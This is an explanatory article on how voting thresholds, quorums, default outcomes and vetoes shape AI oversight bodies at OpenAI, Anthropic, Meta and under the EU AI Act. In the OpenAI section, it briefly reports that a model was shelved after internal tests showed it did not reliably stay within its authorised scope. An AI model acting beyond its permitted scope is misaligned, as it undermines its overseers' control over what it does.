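# Decision rules and veto powers in oversight bodies for AI systems

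## What a voting rule decides: approval, revocation, objection and quorum

An oversight body for AI systems judges whether a developer may release a model and whether a released model may stay in use. It may be a committee of a company's board, an independent panel that the company pays for, or a public authority. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), which sets out the choices founders of such a body face, predicts that virtually all boards will decide by voting. The founders must therefore set a voting rule, which covers who votes, how many votes pass a motion, how many members must attend, and what happens if a motion fails.

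AI companies now face such choices. In December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said that the companies behind its AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance. Legislatures, courts and regulatory commissions have faced the same choices for much longer, and their experience shows how much the outcome can depend on procedural details that seem minor.

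### A committee of five and a council of 25

Suppose a council of 25 members picks five of its own to sit as a committee, and a developer asks to release a new model. The committee studies the application and needs three votes to approve the release. This number is its approval threshold. The council can then overturn the committee's decision, but only if 17 of its 25 members vote to do so. This power is an objection right, and 17 is the objection threshold.

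Under a k-of-n rule, a motion passes if at least k of n members vote for it. In the example body, the committee uses a 3-of-5 rule and the council uses a 17-of-25 rule. Seventeen is the smallest whole number that is at least two thirds of 25, so the council needs a supermajority, meaning any required share of votes above one half. The committee may later want to withdraw an approval. This decision is called a revocation, or a suspension if it lasts for a limited time, and its threshold can differ from the one for approval.

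An objection needs the support of 17 of the council's 25 members, and this high threshold favours the committee. If nine council members refuse to support an objection, only 16 remain, one too few. Nine is the blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a motion. For a body of n members and a threshold of q, its size is n − q + 1, here 25 − 17 + 1. The committee members keep their seats and votes on the council, so the three who approved the model need only six more supporters to protect their decision. The release then goes ahead even though 16 members, 64 percent of the council, want to stop it.

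Raising the objection threshold makes the committee's position stronger still:

| Votes needed to overturn | Blocking minority | Supporters needed besides the three committee votes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 10 |
| 15 | 11 | 8 |
| 17 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 23 | 3 | 0 |

If an objection needs 23 votes in a 25-member body, three people can approve a model and the other 22 cannot overturn the approval. A supermajority requirement for objections therefore gives power to the small group that decided first, which makes it less cautious than it sounds.

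Barring committee members from voting on objections to their own work makes those objections easier for the committee's side to block if the threshold stays at 17. Twenty members remain, and four of them can block an objection (20 − 17 + 1), whereas the committee's majority previously needed six votes from outside the committee. The committee's side needs more outside support than before only if the drafters also lower the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 14, which is two thirds of 20 rounded up, it needs seven votes.

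The Oversight Board (2025) is a working institution that comes close to this design, though it rules on posts rather than AI models. Meta set it up to review the company's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. A panel of five members hears a standard case and drafts a decision, which the whole board then reviews. A majority vote of the board sends the case to a new panel. This objection right is weaker than the one in the example body, because the vote starts a second hearing instead of reversing the result. It is also much easier to use. Under the bylaws' general rule for meetings, a majority of all members must attend and a majority of those present decides, so seven votes could be enough on a board of 25. In expedited cases, which the panel must finish within 30 days, there is no full-board vote.

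### Which members count

The seven votes in that calculation come from counting only the members who attend. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2005) argues that a complete voting rule needs both a fraction and a number to which the fraction applies. "A majority" gives only the fraction. An absolute threshold applies the fraction to the whole membership, while relative counting, which Vermeule calls a simple voting rule, applies it to the members who are present and vote.

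His worked example is an assembly of 100 members in which at least 51 must take part. If the threshold is a share of those taking part, a majority can be as small as 26 votes and a two-thirds majority as small as 34. If it is a share of all members, the figures are 51 and 67. Raising the threshold from a majority to two thirds adds eight votes when only participants count, while counting all members adds at least 25. So for an AI council, the choice between counting participants and counting all members may matter more than the choice between a majority and two thirds.

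The same thing happens in the example body. Suppose that 13 of the 25 council members must attend for a vote on an objection to be valid, and compare an absolute threshold of 17 with a rule that two thirds of those present suffice:

| Members present | Votes needed, absolute threshold | Votes needed, two thirds of those present |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17 | 17 |
| 21 | 17 | 14 |
| 17 | 17, so everyone present | 12 |
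| 16 | cannot pass | 11 |
| 13 | cannot pass | 9 |

The absolute threshold and relative counting give the same result when every member attends. If only 16 attend, an objection fails under the absolute threshold even if all of them support it, because an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If 13 attend, nine members can overturn the committee under relative counting, even if all 12 absent members would have backed it.

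Whether a threshold applies to all members or only to those voting has decided real votes. When the United States Senate considered the Twelfth Amendment, it had 34 members, and the Constitution required two thirds. Twenty-two senators voted for the amendment and ten against, with two not recorded. The 22 votes in favor were more than two thirds of the 32 cast but less than two thirds of the full membership. The amendment became part of the Constitution, so the threshold must have applied only to those voting.

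Vermeule's example of *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh* (1983) is closer to the situation of an AI committee and its council. American federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three judges, and the full court can vote to rehear a case. In *Lewis*, five of the eight available judges wanted the full court to take the case. The request failed because the court's rule required a majority of all ten of its judges, or six votes.

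Abstentions can also change the result. Suppose 13 of the council's 25 members attend: six vote for an objection, three vote against and four abstain. The objection fails under the absolute threshold. It also fails if the rule requires two thirds of those present, which is nine votes. If the rule requires two thirds of those present and voting, the objection passes with exactly the six votes it needs, and six members overturn a committee decision.

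Relative counting exposes a body to what Jeremy Bentham called "intentional surprise", in which an organised minority waits for a day when many of its opponents are away. An absolute threshold prevents this, and Vermeule considers it the better rule in many settings for this reason. But it strongly favours the status quo. It also lets members influence the result without taking a public position, since their absence can pass for illness or other business. Vermeule thinks such cover can do good where open voting would expose members to pressure from narrow interests. In the example body, however, only members who want to protect the committee's approval have this cover, because those who want to overturn it must turn up and vote.

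India's parliament uses both bases for most constitutional amendments, which need a majority of each house's total membership and two thirds of the members present and voting. In the council of 25, with no abstentions, this rule would require 13 votes for an objection when up to 19 members attend, rising to 17 when everyone attends. Nine members could not pass a surprise objection when few others attend, but 16 opponents of a release still could.

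The number of votes needed to reopen a question can also differ from the number needed to settle it. In the Supreme Court of the United States, any four justices can bring a case before the full court, but deciding it takes a majority. Vermeule's *Submajority Rules* (2005) contrasts such provisions, which let a minority take a step on its own, with supermajority rules, which let a minority block change. One example is the power of a fifth of the members present in either house of Congress to force a recorded vote. Founders of an AI council could let five members call an objection vote but require 17 votes to win it. The five could not stop a release, but they could make the other members take a position on it.

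### Quorum

A quorum is the number of members who must be present, or in office, for a decision to be valid. Unlike a voting threshold, it does not depend on how members vote. *How to design an AI ethics board* notes that a quorum can be anything from one member to all of them, that a majority is the natural choice, and that a decision made without a quorum may be void or open to challenge. Where no written rule exists, American courts also start from a majority of members, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, but here too they have disagreed about whether to count all seats or only filled ones. If five of the council's 25 seats are empty, a majority of all seats is 13 and a majority of sitting members is 11.

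A quorum has the most effect in small committees. If the committee of five has a quorum of three and decides by a majority of those present, two people can approve a model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, has the same size, quorum and voting rule under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. By contrast, *Requiring majority approval for actions* (2002), a provision of the U.S. Code, allows the federal Election Assistance Commission to act only with the approval of at least three members, however many attend.

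A permissive rule in the committee and a demanding one in the council can together produce a result that few founders would choose on purpose. For example, two committee members could approve a release against the vote of a third while the other two are away. If 16 council members, including the dissenter, then met and voted unanimously to overturn the approval, they would fall one vote short of the absolute threshold of 17, and the approval would stand with two votes for it and 16 against.

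A quorum also gives members who oppose a proposal a reason to stay away. In the same committee meeting, the third member voted against releasing the model, but her presence made up the quorum that let the two votes for release take effect. If she had stayed at home, the committee could not have approved anything. A fixed threshold of three votes for approval removes this incentive, because two votes are too few whether or not she attends. The Oversight Board instead requires all five panel members to take part and vote, without abstaining. If one of them cannot attend, the panel must reschedule or replace that member.

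Long vacancies can leave a body without a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, a U.S. federal agency that decides labour disputes, once tried to keep operating with two members by treating them as a quorum of a three-member group. In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that two members could not form such a quorum when the group had no third member.

### What happens when nobody reaches the threshold

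Every threshold needs a default outcome that applies if no motion reaches it. In the example body, the committee's decision stands if a council objection falls short of its threshold. The default for the committee's own vote is still undecided, and that choice matters more than the number of votes required.

Raising the five-member committee's threshold from three votes to four can either strengthen the safeguard or protect the developer, depending on whether a model may be released by default. If the law bars a developer from releasing a model until the committee approves it, any two members with doubts can keep it off the market. If the law lets the developer announce a release and proceed unless the committee votes to stop it, any two members who favour the model can prevent the committee from blocking the release.

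The default also changes once a model is in use. Suppose the committee needs four votes to approve a model and four to revoke approval, and three members now favour a model while two oppose it. If the model is new, it stays unreleased. If the committee approved it last year by four votes to one, and one supporter has since changed her mind, it stays in use. The members hold the same opinions in both cases, so the result depends only on when the committee first voted. A suspension only postpones the problem, because the model returns to use when the suspension ends unless four members vote to revoke approval.

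If the committee lets a deadline pass without voting, the application may lapse or count as approved, depending on the rules. If the council takes three weeks to consider an objection, someone has to decide whether the developer must wait. A successful objection achieves little if the developer has already published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, because nobody can recall the copies. The Oversight Board's bylaws settle the equivalent question in Meta's favour by letting it make interim decisions about disputed content while a case is pending, though it must follow the board's ruling afterwards.

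Some laws specify what happens when an oversight body lacks a quorum. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the American government on the safety of its nuclear weapons sites, has a quorum of three. Under the U.S. Code, during certain periods without a quorum, the chairperson may still issue recommendations and open investigations after consulting an eligible member, and must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. Without such a provision, the loss of a quorum stops releases if the body must license them, but allows them to continue if the body can only issue stop orders.

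### Advice, blocking minorities and personal vetoes

This arithmetic assumes that the vote is binding. If the committee is advisory, three votes produce only an opinion, and the company can still release the model. A high threshold for an advisory opinion may help the company, since a divided committee then issues no criticism. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026) argue that an oversight body for AI needs the power to make binding decisions, and that the company should have to respond publicly to its non-binding recommendations. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which already works this way, so they are recommending a system they helped build. The duty to respond is still useful, because it gives an advisory vote a consequence that others can observe.

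When a vote is binding, either a blocking minority or a personal veto can stop a motion. Any nine members of the council form a blocking minority and can defeat an objection, whereas a personal veto belongs to a named person or office. If the committee needs three votes including the chair's, the other four members cannot release the model without her. If it needs all five votes, the blocking minority is one (5 − 5 + 1), so every member has a veto.

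Political scientists call a person or body a veto player if its agreement is needed to change the status quo. A veto player need not belong to the body that votes. For example, to remove a member of the Oversight Board, two thirds of the board must vote for removal, and the managers of the company that administers the board must then approve it with the trustees' consent.

The effect of a veto, like that of a threshold, depends on the default. A chair who can veto approvals can keep a new model off the market. If her veto also covers revocations, she can keep a dangerous model in use against the wishes of her four colleagues. A veto also makes it easier for an outsider to block a decision, since only the chair has to agree, whereas a blocking minority on the council requires nine members. An ordinary council member can have similar power in a single vote. If 16 members support an objection,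 eight oppose it and one is undecided, the undecided member decides the outcome. She has that power only because of how the other 24 are split and may not have it at the next vote, whereas the chair has hers every time.

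## Who can approve, stop or overrule at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both give some power over the company to people whose job is to put safety or the public interest ahead of profit. At OpenAI, a committee of the controlling non-profit can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors and can stop a release only through them. Meta's Oversight Board shows how a small panel and a full board can share a decision, though it has no say over AI models.

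### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for models that could do serious harm, one person decides whether to release a model. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The group only advises and cannot block a release, even with a unanimous warning.

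OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed the company's tests. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and owns 26 percent of it. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general gives the committee these powers. OpenAI signed it in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

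However, Altman does not need the committee's consent beforehand. If he approves a model and the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead, so a committee that was evenly split or lacked a quorum could not stop it.

The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, though this is a slower remedy. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to vote to restrain a business they help to run. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and charities, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. Some foundation directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serves only on the foundation's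 board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

That same month, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Altman or his delegate could have made this decision alone under the framework, and the committee could have forced it on them under the memorandum. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a model, but it is not evidence that the committee would overrule a chief executive who wanted to release one. Legal power may not be enough for that. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later.

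### Anthropic's trust and its directors

Anthropic's prospectus is much clearer about who chooses the board than about who approves a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on releases.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, four of the seven. The trust should have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Frazier asks how independent the trustees are, since the company's founders helped pick the initial ones. He calls the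 choice of five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust has power only through the board, so to stop a release against management's wishes, the trustees would first have to persuade the four directors they elected, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three. If the trustees decide by majority, three of them could begin this process, but the company might release the model before any new directors took their seats.

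Advance warning can reduce this problem. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, as it stood shortly before the listing. The certificate required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then act through their directors while there was still time.

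The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him in October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the certificate, the chief executive, Amodei, breaks a tie on the board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the six had split along those lines over a release, he would have decided, even though the trust had the right to choose a majority. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the listing, so the tie-break may have changed since.

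### The founders' share

Shareholders elect the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's listing created five classes of common stock. Only Class A shares, which have one vote each, are for sale to the public. The Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders, holds the only Class F share. That share has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters but plays no part in electing the trust's four directors.

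The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Any four of them therefore control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. The share votes as a block, so all of its votes are cast as the majority decides, even if the other three founders disagree. Those three could vote their own Class A shares against their colleagues, but they would lose even if every other shareholder joined them, because the opposition would have only 49.9 percent of the vote. Four founders can therefore choose three of Anthropic's directors.

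Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if all of them vote, but if one leaves, the remaining six can split three against three. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the prospectus and its earlier drafts, if the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If those shareholders favour a motion by 60 percent to 40, the founders' share splits the same way and the motion passes. The other shareholders therefore decide when the founders are deadlocked, so three founders who side with them have little reason to compromise, since a tie gives them the result they want.

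The founders' power has no expiry date. A founder can lose membership of the Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the other members can also remove a founder for cause. The special voting right begins to end only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote, so if three remain, two of them can direct the same 50.1 percent that it now takes four founders to direct.

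Legal 500 found that the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founders' share. In that draft, the trust controlled the company through its majority on the board. The company added the founders' share, called Class F, in a later draft. The trust still chooses four directors, but a single bloc now holds a majority of the general votes, which affects how secure the trust is.

### Who can overrule the trust

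Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, set up in 2023, whose power would grow in stages until they could select a majority of the company's board. A special class of shares, Class T, lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In early 2024 they elected one of the five directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay from that year, reported that the number would rise to two in July and three in November.

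The trust's founders also gave shareholders a way to overrule it. Anthropic said sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajorities would increase as the trust gained power. Overruling the trustees would therefore be easier while they controlled one board seat than after they controlled most of the board.

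Anthropic did not publish the supermajority figures. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. The objection is sound, because "supermajority" can mean anything from just over half to unanimity. Even an exact figure would mean little unless we also knew who held the shares. A 75 percent threshold would be hard to reach if the votes were widely spread, but three allies with a quarter of the votes each could meet it easily.

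AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later supplied some of the missing numbers from the 2024 certificate, which its writer obtained from the State of Delaware. Under the certificate, shareholders could approve a change to the trust provisions either by reaching a set share of all general votes, excluding those of the trust's own shares, or by winning separate votes among the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock (an early class of investor shares) and the other voting preferred shareholders. The board also had to agree.

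| Approval needed to change the trust provisions, 2024 certificate | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Either: share of all general votes | 75% | 85% |
| Or all of these: founders' voting common stock | majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | majority | 50% |
| other voting preferred stock | majority | 75% |
| In both cases: the board | 75% | 75% |

The writer called the shareholder thresholds "pretty low" until November 2025. The condition in the last row probably protected the trust better. Seventy-five percent of a five-member board is four directors, so any two could block a change, and from November 2024 the trust could elect three. On the present board of seven, 75 percent means six directors, so two could still block a change. The trust elects four and can replace any who stop supporting it. If the condition still applies, shareholders cannot change these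 provisions if at least two of those four refuse.

However, these thresholds may well not be the ones that count. loops found no provision in the certificate, as Anthropic had amended it in September 2026, that would let shareholders override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Two years earlier, AI Lab Watch had noticed that one article seemed to forbid Anthropic from disempowering the trust for as long as the special shares existed, though it suspected that it had misread the article. Neither writer claims legal authority. But Anthropic had said that shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. If the certificate does not allow this, another document must, and loops concludes that it must be the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trust.

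The trust agreement may pose a further risk. According to a description that AI Lab Watch quotes, the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough can "enforce" the trust under the agreement. This could mean only that they can sue trustees who neglect their duties, or it could also let investors pressure trustees who make an expensive decision. AI Lab Watch expected most of the company's and shareholders' power over the trust to come from this agreement rather than the certificate.

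Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 introduced employees as another group of voters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which count only on certain matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described a plan to let such shares break ties on some corporate issues. If the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, the employees as a group are a veto player and could preserve the trustees' power by siding with them.

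This check is weaker than it looks, because employees work for the managers whom the trust is supposed to restrain, and many own company stock that would lose value if the trust delayed an important model. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff revolted against the board in support of the chief executive. Anthropic's employees might act differently, particularly if the dispute was about safety and they thought the trustees were right, but the trustees could not count on that.

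The founders' share also changes who could reach a supermajority of shareholders. If an override still required 85 percent of the general votes, as in the 2024 certificate, and the founders' share counted, the founders would start with 50.1 percent. They would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of everyone else's votes. At a 75 percent threshold, they would need only about half of the other votes. The remaining shareholders, with 49.9 percent between them, could not reach either threshold without the founders. On these assumptions, the share protects the trust from outside investors but leaves it more exposed to the founders, several of whom run the company.

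Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he sees it as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. There are few precedents for judging whether it could withstand a serious conflict before then. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever installed a guardian of their mission with power to override investors. One arrangement had ended in failure, another had broken down once, and the third company was about to go public. Three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but none of these guardians has withstood a serious conflict.

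### Meta's Oversight Board

When most of the Oversight Board disagrees with a panel's decision, the case goes to a new panel, which may reach the same result.

How much weaker this is than a power to reverse the decision depends on how the board is split. Take the council of 25 from the example body, let it follow the Oversight Board's procedure, and suppose that a panel has decided by three votes to two. The council then sends the case to five new members, drawn at random from the other 20, and nobody changes their mind. The chance that the new panel reverses the decision is as follows:

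| Council members who oppose the first decision | Under a threshold of 17 | Chance that a new panel reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | decision stands | 60% |
| 16 | decision stands | 87% |
| 17 | decision overturned | 93% |

When 13 members oppose a decision, they are a majority of the council, but a new panel still repeats the decision in about four cases out of ten. With 16 opponents, the Oversight Board's procedure would very probably overturn the decision, while the example body's rules would let it stand because 16 is too few to meet the objection threshold. A second hearing is therefore the stronger check when a clear majority falls just short of the supermajority. In practice, members may also change their minds after hearing the arguments again, which is one reason to hold a second hearing.

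The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta through a promise by the company. In an amended trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta commits that its platforms "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions. Three votes on a board panel therefore have an effect that three votes on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do not have.

A separate trust oversees the company that administers the Oversight Board. Under the December 2025 agreement (Oversight Board, 2026), the trustees can vote, consent to the company's actions and amend its governing agreement. They act as a check on the institution but do not hear appeals in its cases. Anthropic's trustees are similarly removed from individual decisions, but they choose the directors of the AI developer itself.

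### The White House accord

The newest arrangement is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

The committees review compliance, which does not require them to approve anything. A committee that first meets in January 2027 may find that the company broke a promise in November and that customers are already using the model. To stop a release, it would need a power like the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has under the California memorandum, or it would have to persuade the full board. A board committee usually has only the powers the board gives it, and the board can usually take them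 back. At Anthropic, the trust elects four of the seven directors, which is enough to decide such a dispute if the board votes by simple majority.

The auditor has no vote. An audit could still affect the outcome, because directors who have read a critical report will find it harder to claim later that they did not know of a problem. If only management sees the report, though, the auditor can do little more than OpenAI's internal advisory group. A report that also goes to the committee, the trustees or the public gives people with the power to act a reason to do so.

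What the companies mean by an independent committee also matters. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one group holds most of the general votes, and such companies can claim exemptions from some governance requirements. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, but according to Financial Express, Anthropic expects to use an exemption for its nominating and corporate governance committee, which will not. A compliance committee modeled on the audit committee would exclude the executives who decide on releases, while one modeled on the nominating committee could include them.

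### Which rules are public

The most important gap concerns Anthropic, whose trust agreement was not public in October 2026. That agreement probably determines who can dissolve the trust and by what majority. A voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party, was also private and could oblige the trustees to choose directors in a certain way. A third private contract, on investors' rights, probably gives some powers to the director whom the preferred shareholders then elected. loops thought Anthropic might publish the trust and voting agreements as part of the listing, and urged it to publish them immediately.

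OpenAI's memorandum with California is public, so outsiders can see that the committee has the power to halt a release. They are much less likely to learn how it uses that power. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law does not require companies to disclose much.

| Body | Who approves | Who can stop | Who can overrule | Votes needed | Published or not |
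|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The CEO or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee | The foundation, by replacing the company's directors | One person approves; the number needed to halt a release depends on the committee's voting rule | The power to halt a release is public |
| Anthropic's board | No explicit rule on releases that Frazier had seen | A majority of directors | The trust, by replacing its four directors | Four of seven if all vote; the CEO broke ties before the listing | Certificate and prospectus are public |
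| Anthropic's general shareholder vote | Class A and Class F shareholders | Any four of the seven founders | Nobody among the other shareholders | More than half of the votes, of which the founders' share has 50.1% | Public |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees elect four directors | The trustees can remove them | The founders together with the employees, according to Mowshowitz | 2024 certificate: 85% of general votes or separate class votes, plus 75% of the board; may no longer apply | Trust agreement not public in October 2026 |
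| Meta's Oversight Board | A panel of five, on content only | A majority of the full board, by sending the case to a new panel | The new panel | Three of five on a panel; a majority of those present on the full board | Public |
| Committees under the White House accord | They review compliance | Depends on the powers each board gives them | Usually the full board | Depends on each company's rules | The promise to set them up is public |

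## Voting rules in the EU AI Act and in proposed AI regulators

AI companies write most of the rules for their own oversight bodies and can often rewrite them, but in the European Union, legislation sets the rules. The 2024 AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives roles to the European Commission (the EU's executive), the 27 member states and a panel of scientists. Most votes under the Act are advisory. The Commission makes the binding decisions about individual general-purpose models. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council, can object when the Commission changes certain general rules.

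### The member states' board

The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and national governments on applying the AI Act. Under its rules of procedure (2024), each state has one vote. The board aims for consensus, which the chair can declare unless a member objects. If any member asks for a formal vote, a proposal needs a simple majority of all members, or 14 of 27. Because this threshold is fixed, a state's absence has the same effect as a vote against.

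In a written vote, unlike at a meeting, silence counts as agreement. Suppose ten states support an opinion on a new model, five oppose it and 12 do nothing. At a meeting the opinion would fail, four votes short. In writing it would pass by 22 to five. A written proposal could pass with no active supporters if 13 states objected and the other 14 did not respond. Fourteen members can insist on a meeting instead, but the same number could also defeat the proposal by objecting in writing.

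The chair and the Commission's AI Office may propose a written vote, which gives them some influence over whether a missing reply helps or hurts a proposal. The AI Office has no vote of its own, but it calls the board's meetings and drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair. According to MLex's *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge*, Austria wants an overhaul of the board's rules that could limit the Commission's influence and strengthen an elected chair. Amending the rules takes a two-thirds majority, which is 18 states if all 27 are counted. The 2024 text does not specify whether absent members count.

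### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel deals mainly with general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms. The Commission appointed them in June 2026.

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, under Article 90 of the Act, which Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) reproduces. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

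*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the scientific panel's members to approve an alert, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. The regulation sets no separate quorum and hardly needs one under ordinary voting, because 31 members must take part for an alert to pass. Thirty members can block an alert by voting against it, abstaining or not responding.

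The panel's own rules could make it harder to block an alert. The regulation requires these rules to cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a member who does not reply counts as agreeing. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, 30 members could still block one, but only if they all objected in time. The panel adopts its rules by a simple majority of its members, and its secretariat must agree. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, so Commission staff can block a change in how the panel votes.

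If one third of the members (20 of 60) agree, the expert in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer. This is a submajority rule of the kind Vermeule describes, because a minority can start an inquiry that the majority does not want. The AI Office must answer the request but can refuse it if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate. The threshold for alerts is higher because of what an alert could mean for the developer, according to the regulation's preamble.

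### From an alert to a decision

Under the Act, training a model with more than 10^25 computing operations creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities and therefore counts as a model with systemic risk. Its developer then has extra duties, such as reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with slightly less than that amount, and several panel members suspect that it is just as capable as models above the line. Their warning would go through these steps:

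| Step | How the decision is made | Who can stop it at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members draft an alert | Members can start on their own initiative | Nobody |
| The panel votes | 31 of 60 | Any 30 members |
| The AI Office assesses the alert | Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert | The AI Office, by closing the alert |
| The AI Office informs the member states' board | No vote | Nobody |
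| The Commission requests documents or evaluates the model | The Commission decides | The Commission, by declining to act |
| The Commission designates the model as having systemic risk | The Commission decides | The Commission; afterwards, the EU courts |

The panel cannot make the AI Office act, and a vote of 60 to 0 has the same legal effect as one of 31 to 29. If the office closes an alert, the panel has no right to object. The office can also ask for more information, and the two-week period starts only once it has a complete alert.

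The panel cannot protect a developer from having its model designated under Article 52 of the Act. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert from the panel can lead to a designation. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, so the 30 members who block an alert do not block the designation. The panel's vote still matters because the Commission will find it hard to defend ignoring a reasoned warning from most of its own experts if the model later causes harm.

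The member states have little more power over the outcome. The AI Office must inform their board before it launches any measure. Fourteen states could adopt an opinion against the measure, but the Commission could still go ahead. When the commissioners decide together, the EU treaties require a majority of 14 of the 27, but the commissioners can also delegate decisions. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and here too neither the panel nor the board has a veto.

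In July 2026, the EU expanded the AI Office's power to make decisions alone. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the office the only enforcer of the AI Act for most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the office to investigate, and the office must announce within four months whether it will use its powers, giving reasons if it will not. Before banning a system from a country's market, the office must notify that country's authority, but it does not need the authority's consent.

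### Objecting to a delegated act

The Commission could also respond to the model in this example by lowering the computing threshold for every developer. It would need to do so through a delegated act, a measure that supplements or amends parts of a law using power the lawmakers have given the Commission. Parliament and the Council can then object.

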